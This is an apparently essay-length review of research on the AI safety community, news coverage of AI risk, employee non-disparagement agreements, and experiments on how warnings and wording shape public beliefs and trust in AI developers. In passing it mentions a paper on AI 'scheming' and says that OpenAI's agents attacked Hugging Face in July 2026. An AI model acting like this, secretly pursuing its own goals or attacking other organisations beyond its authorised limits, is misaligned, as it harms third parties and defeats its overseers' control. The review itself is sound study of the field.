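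Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group that reads *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI, and follows online forums about those dangers. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Ahmed and colleagues argue that four activities sustain the community she has joined: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

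These activities can reinforce one another. Suppose a donor who fears extinction offers a prize for the best essay on controlling a superintelligent machine. The student enters because a forecast on the forum has convinced her that time is short. The judges come from the same community, and next year's student group reads the winning essay. A labour lawyer with different worries about AI may never hear of the prize, even if nobody tries to exclude her.

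The field also had rich backers. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave money to research, media and other projects that spread these ideas. The fund dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong".

Their account has become the standard source for the criticism that AI safety's research culture is narrow. De and colleagues cite it on the risk of an "epistemic monoculture" and on the field's deference to corporate interests. According to the notes for the podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the community also depends on a sense of urgency that it reproduces itself, much of it rooted in American hostility to China.

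Donors, student societies and prizes also help to build respectable fields such as cancer research, so their presence alone doesn't discredit a field's results. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities, including the "AI ethics" researchers who focus on present harms. Their study therefore cannot show that AI safety is narrower than those communities.

### What has changed since 2024

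Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a more recent case that the field is insular. Universities once regarded the subject as fringe, but a Harvard researcher now calls it a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Funding still comes largely from donors close to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

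The article also describes the drawbacks of such closeness. It quotes a paper on "scheming" (when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals) that warns of groupthink because a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the alarming studies. METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as a model for independent oversight, has staff from leading AI companies and from organisations linked to effective altruism. One reader replied on Transformer's website that most MATS scholars do publish at mainstream conferences, and that the rest work on questions academics find uninteresting. The reader gave no figures, but counting the papers would show where MATS scholars publish.

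Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 down to 6,442 on safety or ethics and classified them by keywords. They report that 83.1% of collaborations paired two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. With two groups of roughly equal size, chance would produce about half.

However, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had written on both subjects by the same keyword measure. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if the calculation left these authors out or counted each of them under just one subject. The divide between specialists is real, but the 83.1% probably understates how many researchers cross it.

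*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers with anticipating what AI might become able to do, but concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. The ethics papers came from the proceedings of two conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected many of the safety papers from the websites of research organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies therefore contribute directly to the literature that defines the dangers of their own products.

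The boundary of the field matters because it determines who counts as an expert. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, a lawyer who studies discrimination by hiring software is a safety researcher. They argue that people in AI safety often talk as though the field were narrower.

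### Whom journalists quote

The best-known count of news sources dates from 2018. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's announcement, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of articles focused on new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior people, which was nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. The announcement calls the 33% a share of articles, but the institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* gives the matching figure for academics, about 17%, as a share of sources.

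Brennen mentioned cuts to specialist science and technology reporting as background. A reporter with two hours to write about a new chatbot can easily use the company's announcement and interview its chief executive. It takes longer to find an independent academic who has tested the product, and longer still to find a patient it misled.

In Canada, researchers cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found "very few critical voices" in established media. A more recent study, described in Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined whom *The New York Times* mentioned or quoted from January to March 2024 and concluded that the technology industry had disproportionate influence. The *Times* quoted the industry heavily even though it had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement only weeks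 earlier.

An article can quote three executives and still be damning. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023 was more nuanced and critical than earlier complaints about hype would suggest.

Counts of quoted sources appear to stop in early 2024, before much of the public argument between AI companies and their own staff. A new count would need better categories than industry, government and academia. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper, finds that people with "hybrid credentials" connect universities and companies in AI safety research. If a newspaper quotes a professor whose laboratory is funded by an AI developer, a coder who records only "academic" will overstate the independence of the coverage. The count should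 also have a separate category for people whom AI has harmed, who would otherwise be coded as "other".

### Whose idea of risk the news adopts

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to summarise the moral of each of 8,924 news articles about AI in a sentence and a few keywords. The articles were published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of the North American articles were unusually likely to be about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, and less likely to be about progress or cooperation.

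"Exploitation", "greed" and "bias" sound more like the companies' critics than like an executive's warning about superintelligence, so these words don't suggest that journalists simply adopted the developers' idea of risk. Brennen and colleagues had already found that left-leaning British outlets emphasised discrimination and privacy, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics.

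Piper and Pearman then asked whether North American journalists were worried about AI in particular or gloomy in general. They compared the articles with 4,000 others that had turned up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI.

| Estimated share of negative articles | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Not mainly about AI | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

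North American journalists wrote more negatively about AI than others did, but they wrote even more negatively about other subjects. The comparison is imperfect because all these articles contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", sometimes only in a name such as Air India, so they weren't a random sample of the news.

Piper and Pearman also found that North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5.0 points when they compared articles of similar tone. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since an article that warns about AI is often negative because of the warning. The comparison with other news is better evidence that the press's general negativity, and not only executives' alarming statements, explains the cautious coverage.

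### How people who work with AI argue about it

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined a much larger collection of texts with interviews. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, using only the sentences near a term such as "chatbot", and 1,391,195 posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Their program placed words used in similar contexts close together and then identified clusters. One cluster from the newspapers included "openai", "ousted" and "altman".

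They used early versions of these clusters as topics for 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times, so there were 44 interviewees. Anthis found them through LinkedIn events about AI. Half lived in the United States, 77% were men, and managers and data scientists were the largest groups. He coded all the interviews himself.

Three disputes stood out. The first, about method, was between people who want experts to build rules into AI systems and people who expect abilities to emerge from more data and computing power. The second, about mind, was over whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. The third, about morality, was mainly over whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees who discussed moral questions usually stressed either the benefits or the risks. One said that he would "switch off completely" when he heard a word like "catastrophic".

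The professionals also found it hard to say who was responsible for AI's harms. Several blamed the data, and they consistently left difficult trade-offs to other people and institutions. De and colleagues found that company documents are vague about accountability. If individual professionals are equally vague in conversation, that vagueness may partly reflect how the industry thinks, and not only a public relations strategy.

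Anthis and colleagues suggest that a warning can lose its call for regulation as it spreads. An investor may hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" as just "Superintelligence is coming". They cite Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent years arguing against building such systems, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They present this mechanism as plausible but did not measure whether any wording changed the course of AI development.

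The study's evidence comes mostly from people whose views were already being heard. Twitter had long verified mainly prominent accounts, and people who attend professional events on LinkedIn tend to have careers in the field. The study is a good guide to how such people disagree, but it is unlikely to include the translator.

### How developers can limit who speaks

Developers control the models that outsiders want to study. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced systems. But some employees said they had little more access than academics.

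Employees of AI developers may need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher told Transformer that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous, and any company has some legitimate secrets to protect.

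Companies also pay for research, and a scientist who depends on a developer for a grant or free computing time has a reason to avoid offending it. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the introduction to a journal issue, in which Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science can publish. Ahmed and colleagues' critical article appeared in the same issue, so the constraint evidently doesn't extend to every journal.

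Lobbying affects whom legislators hear and can keep a proposal off the agenda, which Lukes counted as a form of power. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's donation may lead to better laws, but few associations of translators could afford to match either side.

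### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*) that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that they had made this promise. OpenAI paid employees partly in equity, which could be worth far more than their salaries, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused, and estimated that the equity he could lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

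Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should not have been in any document, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company papers bearing Altman's signature that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity. This doesn't prove that he lied, since an executive can sign a document without studying every clause, but he was responsible for what he had signed. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises, except mutual ones, and said that it would remove the terms from its exit papers.

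OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but that is a weak defence because a threat can work without being carried out. If 40 researchers left and 39 signed, the public would hear from one critic and might conclude that the 39 were satisfied. The secrecy clause made this mistake more likely, since a journalist couldn't tell a contented former employee from one who had promised to keep quiet. Bitektine and Haack's model predicts the same error when dissenters are silent.

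In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and that some had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Nobody appears to have shown that Anthropic threatened to cancel vested equity, the most coercive part of OpenAI's arrangement.

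### Where the critics' credibility and money come from

Researchers who resign in public have an advantage as witnesses because they have seen the company from inside and usually give up money or position to speak. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

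Leike soon joined Anthropic, so a sceptic could say that he was promoting a rival. Sharma said that he hoped to study poetry, which makes a commercial motive hard to imagine. But a resignation reflects only one person's judgement. The most worried people are the most likely to leave, and colleagues who saw the same evidence and stayed may sincerely disagree, or may have a financial reason to stay, such as unvested shares. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly in this industry. Specific claims that others can check, such as the wording of an exit agreement, are better evidence than a general statement of alarm.

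Campaign groups have less inside knowledge and need other grounds for credibility. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, can claim to represent worried citizens. Yet Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community focused on existential risk warned of the danger before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. A group that claims to speak for humanity should be able to say how many members it has and how it chooses its demands.

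Some critics are funded by people with interests in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped to start the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This doesn't mean the institute speaks for Anthropic, especially since a pause would have stopped Anthropic as well. But readers should know about such links, just as they should know who funds the academics a developer favours.

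In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised its restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home and that it covered private messages about a California AI law. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode. Kwon's question was reasonable, but a small charity needs lawyers to answer a subpoena, and that expense may deter other critics from speaking up. A public register of donations to such groups, and of developers' grants to researchers, would supply much of the same information without singling anyone out.

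### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They were in a stronger position than most critics because they understood the technology and their employers could not easily replace them. But they depended on those employers for salaries and shares, which gave them a reason to choose words their managers could accept. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

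This could be a sign of influence. Amodei's September essay had almost the same phrase as its title, and by the end of November Anthropic had delayed training its next model. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month the letter appeared, and Altman was already talking about pacing in July. Executives may have changed their minds because of the attack, or they may have agreed with their staff from the start.

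The endorsements could also be what the Prague thesis on company websites calls co-optation. A letter from employees puts pressure on a company partly because it shows internal disagreement. Once the chief executive agrees, journalists can report that everyone at the company wants the same thing, and a campaigner who still wants a halt then looks more extreme. The company also gets to decide what "pacing" means, as Anthropic did when it chose the length of its own delay.

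Influence and absorption can occur together, since a company may slow down a little to keep control of how much it slows down. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether executives saw the letter before it was published, and whether either company then did something it had previously refused to do. It would also help to know what happens to employees who signed the letter and later say publicly that their company is still moving too fast.

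## Experiments on how messages change beliefs about AI risk and developers

When critics write that an executive's warning makes his company look powerful, or that describing a chatbot as a thinker hides the people who built it, they are making claims about readers. The text alone can't confirm these claims, and a survey can't easily confirm them either. If people who have read Amodei's essays fear AI more than people who haven't, they may have read the essays because they were already afraid.

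Random assignment solves this problem. If a researcher tosses a coin for each of 2,000 people to decide who reads an essay, the two groups will contain about the same number of worriers, engineers and people who dislike Amodei. They will also roughly match on traits she didn't think to measure, so she can attribute any gap in beliefs that is too big to be luck to the essay. She can also isolate the effect of one feature of a text by giving the groups versions of an article that differ only in that feature. Many researchers preregister their experiments, which means they put their hypotheses on record before collecting data, so they can't later present a lucky result as the one they were looking for.

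### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a version of this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023, as did a *Nature* editorial the same year. On this view, people have limited attention, so someone who has just read about a superintelligence wiping out humanity will care less about software that rejects job applicants because of their race. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies.

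Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

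Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to human existence, another's covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's described AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

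Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table gives the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
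| AI can cause existential harm | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause present harms | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause present harms | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms are likely | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
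| Present harms would matter | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms would matter | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few differences will look convincing by chance, so the adjusted P values correct for the number of tests.

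The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, the equivalent of one reader in four moving up one point. This gives some support to the idea that warnings make AI look powerful, but seeing AI as dangerously powerful doesn't necessarily make people want to buy it.

Ratings of present harms rose in six of the seven estimates, though they should have fallen if the distraction claim were right. The exception came in the second experiment, where the rating of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop just missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold after adjustment, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

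The paper's title claims that there is no effect, which is a stronger claim than that none was found. The third experiment comes fairly close to supporting it. By my calculation from the published estimates and unadjusted P values, the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points in any of the three ten-point ratings of present harms. So if extinction headlines do distract readers, they probably distract them only a little, at least in the first few minutes.

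These results don't rule out another version of the claim, which is about institutions rather than individual readers. A reader can rate both present and long-term risks as very worrying. But a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings, and a foundation that spends $10 million on research into superintelligence can't spend the same money on discrimination. Long-term risks could therefore draw time and money away from present ones without any reader becoming less concerned, and researchers would have to count hearings, articles and grants to detect it. Hoes made a narrower claim than the paper's title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

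Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition for responsible development, but they did not measure trust in developers. The headlines also looked like ordinary news, so we can't learn from the experiments how people react when the head of an AI company gives the warning.

### Warnings and human-like descriptions

Rehak's objection to describing AI systems as agents that act and decide also assumes that this language affects what readers think. If a newspaper writes that a chatbot "decided" to lie, its readers may blame the chatbot and forget about the company. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes opinions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

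Hou and colleagues recruited Americans on Prolific between January and May 2026 and gave each person seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some people read about large language models, and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. The researchers edited the articles into two versions, one that described the systems in human-like terms and one that used plain terms. In the human-like version, people read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which the plain version replaced with "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read unedited warnings of catastrophe, including one that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

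Everyone answered questions before and after reading. Hou and colleagues dropped people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815. Of these, 175 had read the human-like text about language models and 162 the plain one. Another 191 had read the human-like text about recommendation systems and 190 the plain one. The remaining 97 had read the warning.

The results take the form of Bayes factors:

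BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A BF₁₀ of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if reading the text changed opinions as if it didn't. BF₀₁ is the inverse, so a high value is evidence that opinions did not change, which a P value cannot provide. By convention, a factor below 3 in either direction is weak evidence. The result also depends on how large researchers assume any effect would be, so Hou and colleagues repeated the main analysis assuming smaller and larger effects and got similar answers.

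People who read the warning came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (BF₁₀ = 147,324) and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe (BF₁₀ = 36.87). The evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users (BF₀₁ = 4.83) or to developers and deployers (BF₀₁ = 3.27), or in their overall view of whether AI would replace human work (BF₀₁ = 7.01). All other results were inconclusive, including those on whether people might lose control of AI, which is surprising because the text was about catastrophe.

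The human-like wording had little effect on participants' answers. When Hou and colleagues analysed language models and recommendation systems together, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the data favoured no effect on seven outcomes, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers. For recommendation systems alone, they favoured no effect on ten outcomes and were inconclusive on three. There was no evidence that the wording mattered more for one technology than for the other, and on four outcomes the data favoured no difference (BF₀₁ between 3.14 and 4.73).

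The questions about responsibility are the best test of Rehak's objection. One described a restaurant whose chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, so a customer arrives to find it closed. Participants ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system itself from most to least responsible. Human-like wording didn't make them rank the developer or deployer any lower. But that option combines the restaurant with the company that trained the model, so a shift of blame from OpenAI to the restaurant would not have changed the answers.

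Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. This is plausible, but they measured the effect of wording by comparing groups, and the effect of the warning by comparing one group's answers before and after reading it. Some of that change may have come from answering a survey twice, or from guessing what the researchers wanted. On safety testing, participants also got different questions the second time, in the same order for everyone, and the later questions may have attracted more pessimistic answers. A fairer test would compare the change among people who read the warning with the change among people who read a neutral text, which anyone can do with the published data. The warning's effect would probably still appear, since its Bayes factor was 147,324.

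The experiment could also have missed a modest effect of wording. With 175 people in one group and 162 in the other, the smallest difference that a conventional test would detect 80% of the time is, by my own calculation:

2.8 × √(1/175 + 1/162) ≈ 0.31 standard deviations

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. The standard deviation here measures how much people typically differed in how far their answers moved. If that standard deviation was about one point on a five-point scale, the difference would have to be about 0.3 of a point to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is slightly more than the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines. Combining the two technologies lowers the figure to about 0.21. So human-like wording probably doesn't have a large immediate effect, but it could easily have a small one, as Hou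 and colleagues acknowledge.

Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. After reading the warning, people used more human-like language. They call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671 and describe 2.893 as weak elsewhere in the same analysis. One of these may be a misprint.

### Which dangers people find compelling

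Campaigners want to know what kind of warning will make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The researchers work for campaign and advocacy organisations (the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations), so they have a stake in the subject, as AI companies do.

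One experiment tested 18 messages about AI, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate everything as important. Messages about jobs ranked as the most compelling, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk ranked last.

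The ranking fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely than existential ones. But Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so they can't show that any message changed a belief or made anyone more likely to write to a politician. The winning message might only be the best of 18 ineffective ones. Their focus groups give some reason to suspect that messages about jobs were ineffective, because people cared deeply about the subject but rarely connected it with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

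Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did badly enough to lower the whole mental health category's score. People picked the other two as best about as often as worst. Other messages about extinction might likewise have done better than the three tested. Existential risk also came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract says it performed worst "across all demographics".

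Trippenbach and colleagues write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, yet they recommend campaigning on other subjects because those test better. If a developer privately feared extinction but told its staff to talk about jobs, critics would probably call the developer manipulative. The campaigners could reply that lost jobs and harm to children are serious problems in their own right, and that nobody has to begin with their greatest fear. That defence is reasonable, and it would be equally reasonable if a company made it.

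### From beliefs to support for regulation

A message can change what people believe about AI without much changing what they want done. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured both in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read neither.

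On a scale from −100 to 100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment 8.5 on average. The positive text raised this by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies averaged 41.7 in the control group and changed much less, rising by 5.4 points after the negative text and falling by 4.2 after the positive one. Perhaps people who want AI companies regulated mostly have other reasons, which an article about electricity wouldn't affect.

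Even these small changes are uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues report in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but that estimate was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The rise in support after the negative text was significant (p = 0.027) in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. They had preregistered the direction, which justifies this test, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054, just above the threshold.

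The positive text had a larger effect on support for subsidies, raising support for government funding of AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because it was about that sort of technology. The negative text was about AI in general and named ChatGPT, and it had broader effects. Its readers' expectations of AI's effect on humanity were 10.5 points more negative, and they expected to use chatbots less. Because the texts differed in subject as well as tone, we can't conclude that negative messages have broader effects than positive ones.

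Half the texts cited a scientific source and half a news article, and the type of source made almost no difference. But neither source had an obvious interest in the answer. Readers might have been more suspicious of the claim about buildings if it had come from Google, which sells AI and runs the data centres.

### What a single reading can show

In all these experiments, participants were paid to read something and answered questions almost immediately. Most had presumably seen warnings about AI before, and one more might add little even if the first few had mattered a great deal. A small effect in an experiment is therefore compatible with a large effect over several years. An effect measured right after reading could also be large but brief, since people may forget a frightening article within days. Asking the same people again later would show whether the effect lasts, and Brodeur and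 colleagues recommend studying this.

Participants probably also read more carefully than usual. Hou and colleagues offered $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour, tested people after every article, and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. Excluding people after they have read the text can also make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The test removed 38 of the 200 people who read the plain text about language models, and 25 who read the human-like version. If the plain text was duller and more of its impatient readers failed the test, the remaining groups were no longer quite alike.

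Paid online participants aren't typical of the public, and Hou and colleagues note that Prolific's users differ from it in age and education. This doesn't bias the comparison between groups, since every group came from the same pool. But an 80-year-old who has never used a chatbot might react differently from the average participant.

The lack of competing messages is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in beliefs about AI developers. In September 2026, people who heard about Amodei's call for a slower pace could also read claims that it was a marketing ploy. An experiment that shows people only the call measures its effect when nobody disputes it. All these experiments also finished before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A headline about AI escaping human control might have sounded like science fiction to Hoes and Gilardi's participants in 2024, and would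 sound less so now.

### What makes people trust an AI company

Few experiments vary what an AI developer says or does and then measure how far people trust it. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) comes closest. In February 2024, the researchers asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies. Each description had five lines, covering the company's openness, attitude to society, standards, training data and technical performance. Each line had three possible versions, which made 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40, and the analysis left out the first 13 as practice.

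A company with the worst version of every line received an estimated grade of 2.9. Better versions raised it as follows.

| The company... | Instead of... | Added to grade |
|---|---|---|
| explains fully how its AI works | explaining nothing | 1.82 |
| explains selectively how its AI works | explaining nothing | 0.87 |
| sees its technology's benefits for society and uses customers' feedback | doing neither | 1.52 |
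| sees the benefits but ignores feedback | doing neither | 0.69 |
| follows international industry standards | following its own | 0.62 |
| follows national industry standards | following its own | 0.47 |
| makes AI that copes with many complex situations | making AI for standard ones | 0.14 |

When participants chose between pairs of companies, they again favored openness. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the company's good will mattered far more than its technical ability, perhaps because people assumed the product would work. Participants also favored companies that followed outside standards, which suggests that people distinguish between following someone else's rules and writing one's own. It made little difference whether those rules were national or international.

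But the descriptions presented all this as fact, so participants didn't have to decide whether to believe a company that called itself open, which is the hard part in real life. They also never saw an explanation of how any AI worked, so they were rewarding the statement that one existed. The results show which qualities people would value in a company if they could be sure it had them, but they don't show that a company can gain trust by claiming those qualities. The sample was also unusual, since Prissé and colleagues recruited through groups on the messaging app Telegram and two-thirds of participants had a university-level education.

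In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers imagined working for a technology company and coming to believe that its most advanced model had subjective experience. About 54% of those told nothing about safeguards supported the project, compared with 22% of those assigned a version without safeguards. The gap suggests that safeguards can matter a lot to experts, although the experiment measured support for the project rather than trust in the company. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) found that Americans trusted companies less when those companies used AI, but this finding doesn't cover the companies that build it.

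Research on apologies mostly concerns machines that apologise for their own mistakes. The review *AI Apology* (2024) reports mixed evidence on whether explanations repair trust, and describes one experiment in which an explanation worked less well than a promise to do better. These findings may not apply to companies, because a chief executive's admission of fault, unlike a robot's, could be used against him in a lawsuit.

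There is more evidence on audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessments and to direct government testing, and there is some experimental evidence that people value external audits more than internal ones. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues varied the features of election audits in experiments with 2,000 Americans. An audit's findings mattered much less than how officials conducted it, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. If people judged AI audits in the same way, a developer would gain a good deal of trust by admitting independent evaluators, even if their findings were mediocre. That would help the developer more than the public, which also needs to pay attention to the findings.

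Asking people what would change their minds is easier than running an experiment, but people are often wrong about how they would react to something that hasn't happened. In August 2026, Just Capital (2026) asked Americans whether a pause in AI development would increase their trust. Of those who said it would make no difference, 43% explained that it wouldn't change their distrust of AI, and 23% said they already trusted it. These answers can't replace a comparison between people who have heard about a real pause and people who haven't.

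### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to randomly assign people to read different statements about the same real developer and then ask how much they trust that developer. Six groups would be enough to start.

| Each group reads about... | Compare with... | To learn whether... |
|---|---|---|
| a new product | – | (baseline) |
| a vague promise to put safety first | the new product | a promise alone raises trust |
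| a promise that names a test result that would stop a release | the vague promise | people reward a promise they can check |
| the same specific promise, with an outside auditor's finding that the company kept it | the specific promise | proof adds anything |
| the chief executive's warning that AI could cause a catastrophe | the new product | admitting the danger raises or lowers trust |
| the same warning from a professor with no ties to the company | the chief executive's warning | it matters who gives the warning |

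Researchers should use real statements where they can, since inventing a promise by OpenAI would mislead participants until researchers corrected it. Apologies need a separate experiment, in which everyone reads about the same incident and then sees no response, an explanation, an apology, or an apology with a specific policy change.

Bullock and colleagues have already written suitable questions about how far people trust AI companies, whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all current and future versions of it. They averaged the three answers, but in this experiment it would be better to keep them apart. An executive's warning might convince people that he cares about safety and also that he can't control his product. The average might then stay the same, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the warning had no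 effect. The researchers should also ask separately who ought to decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale.

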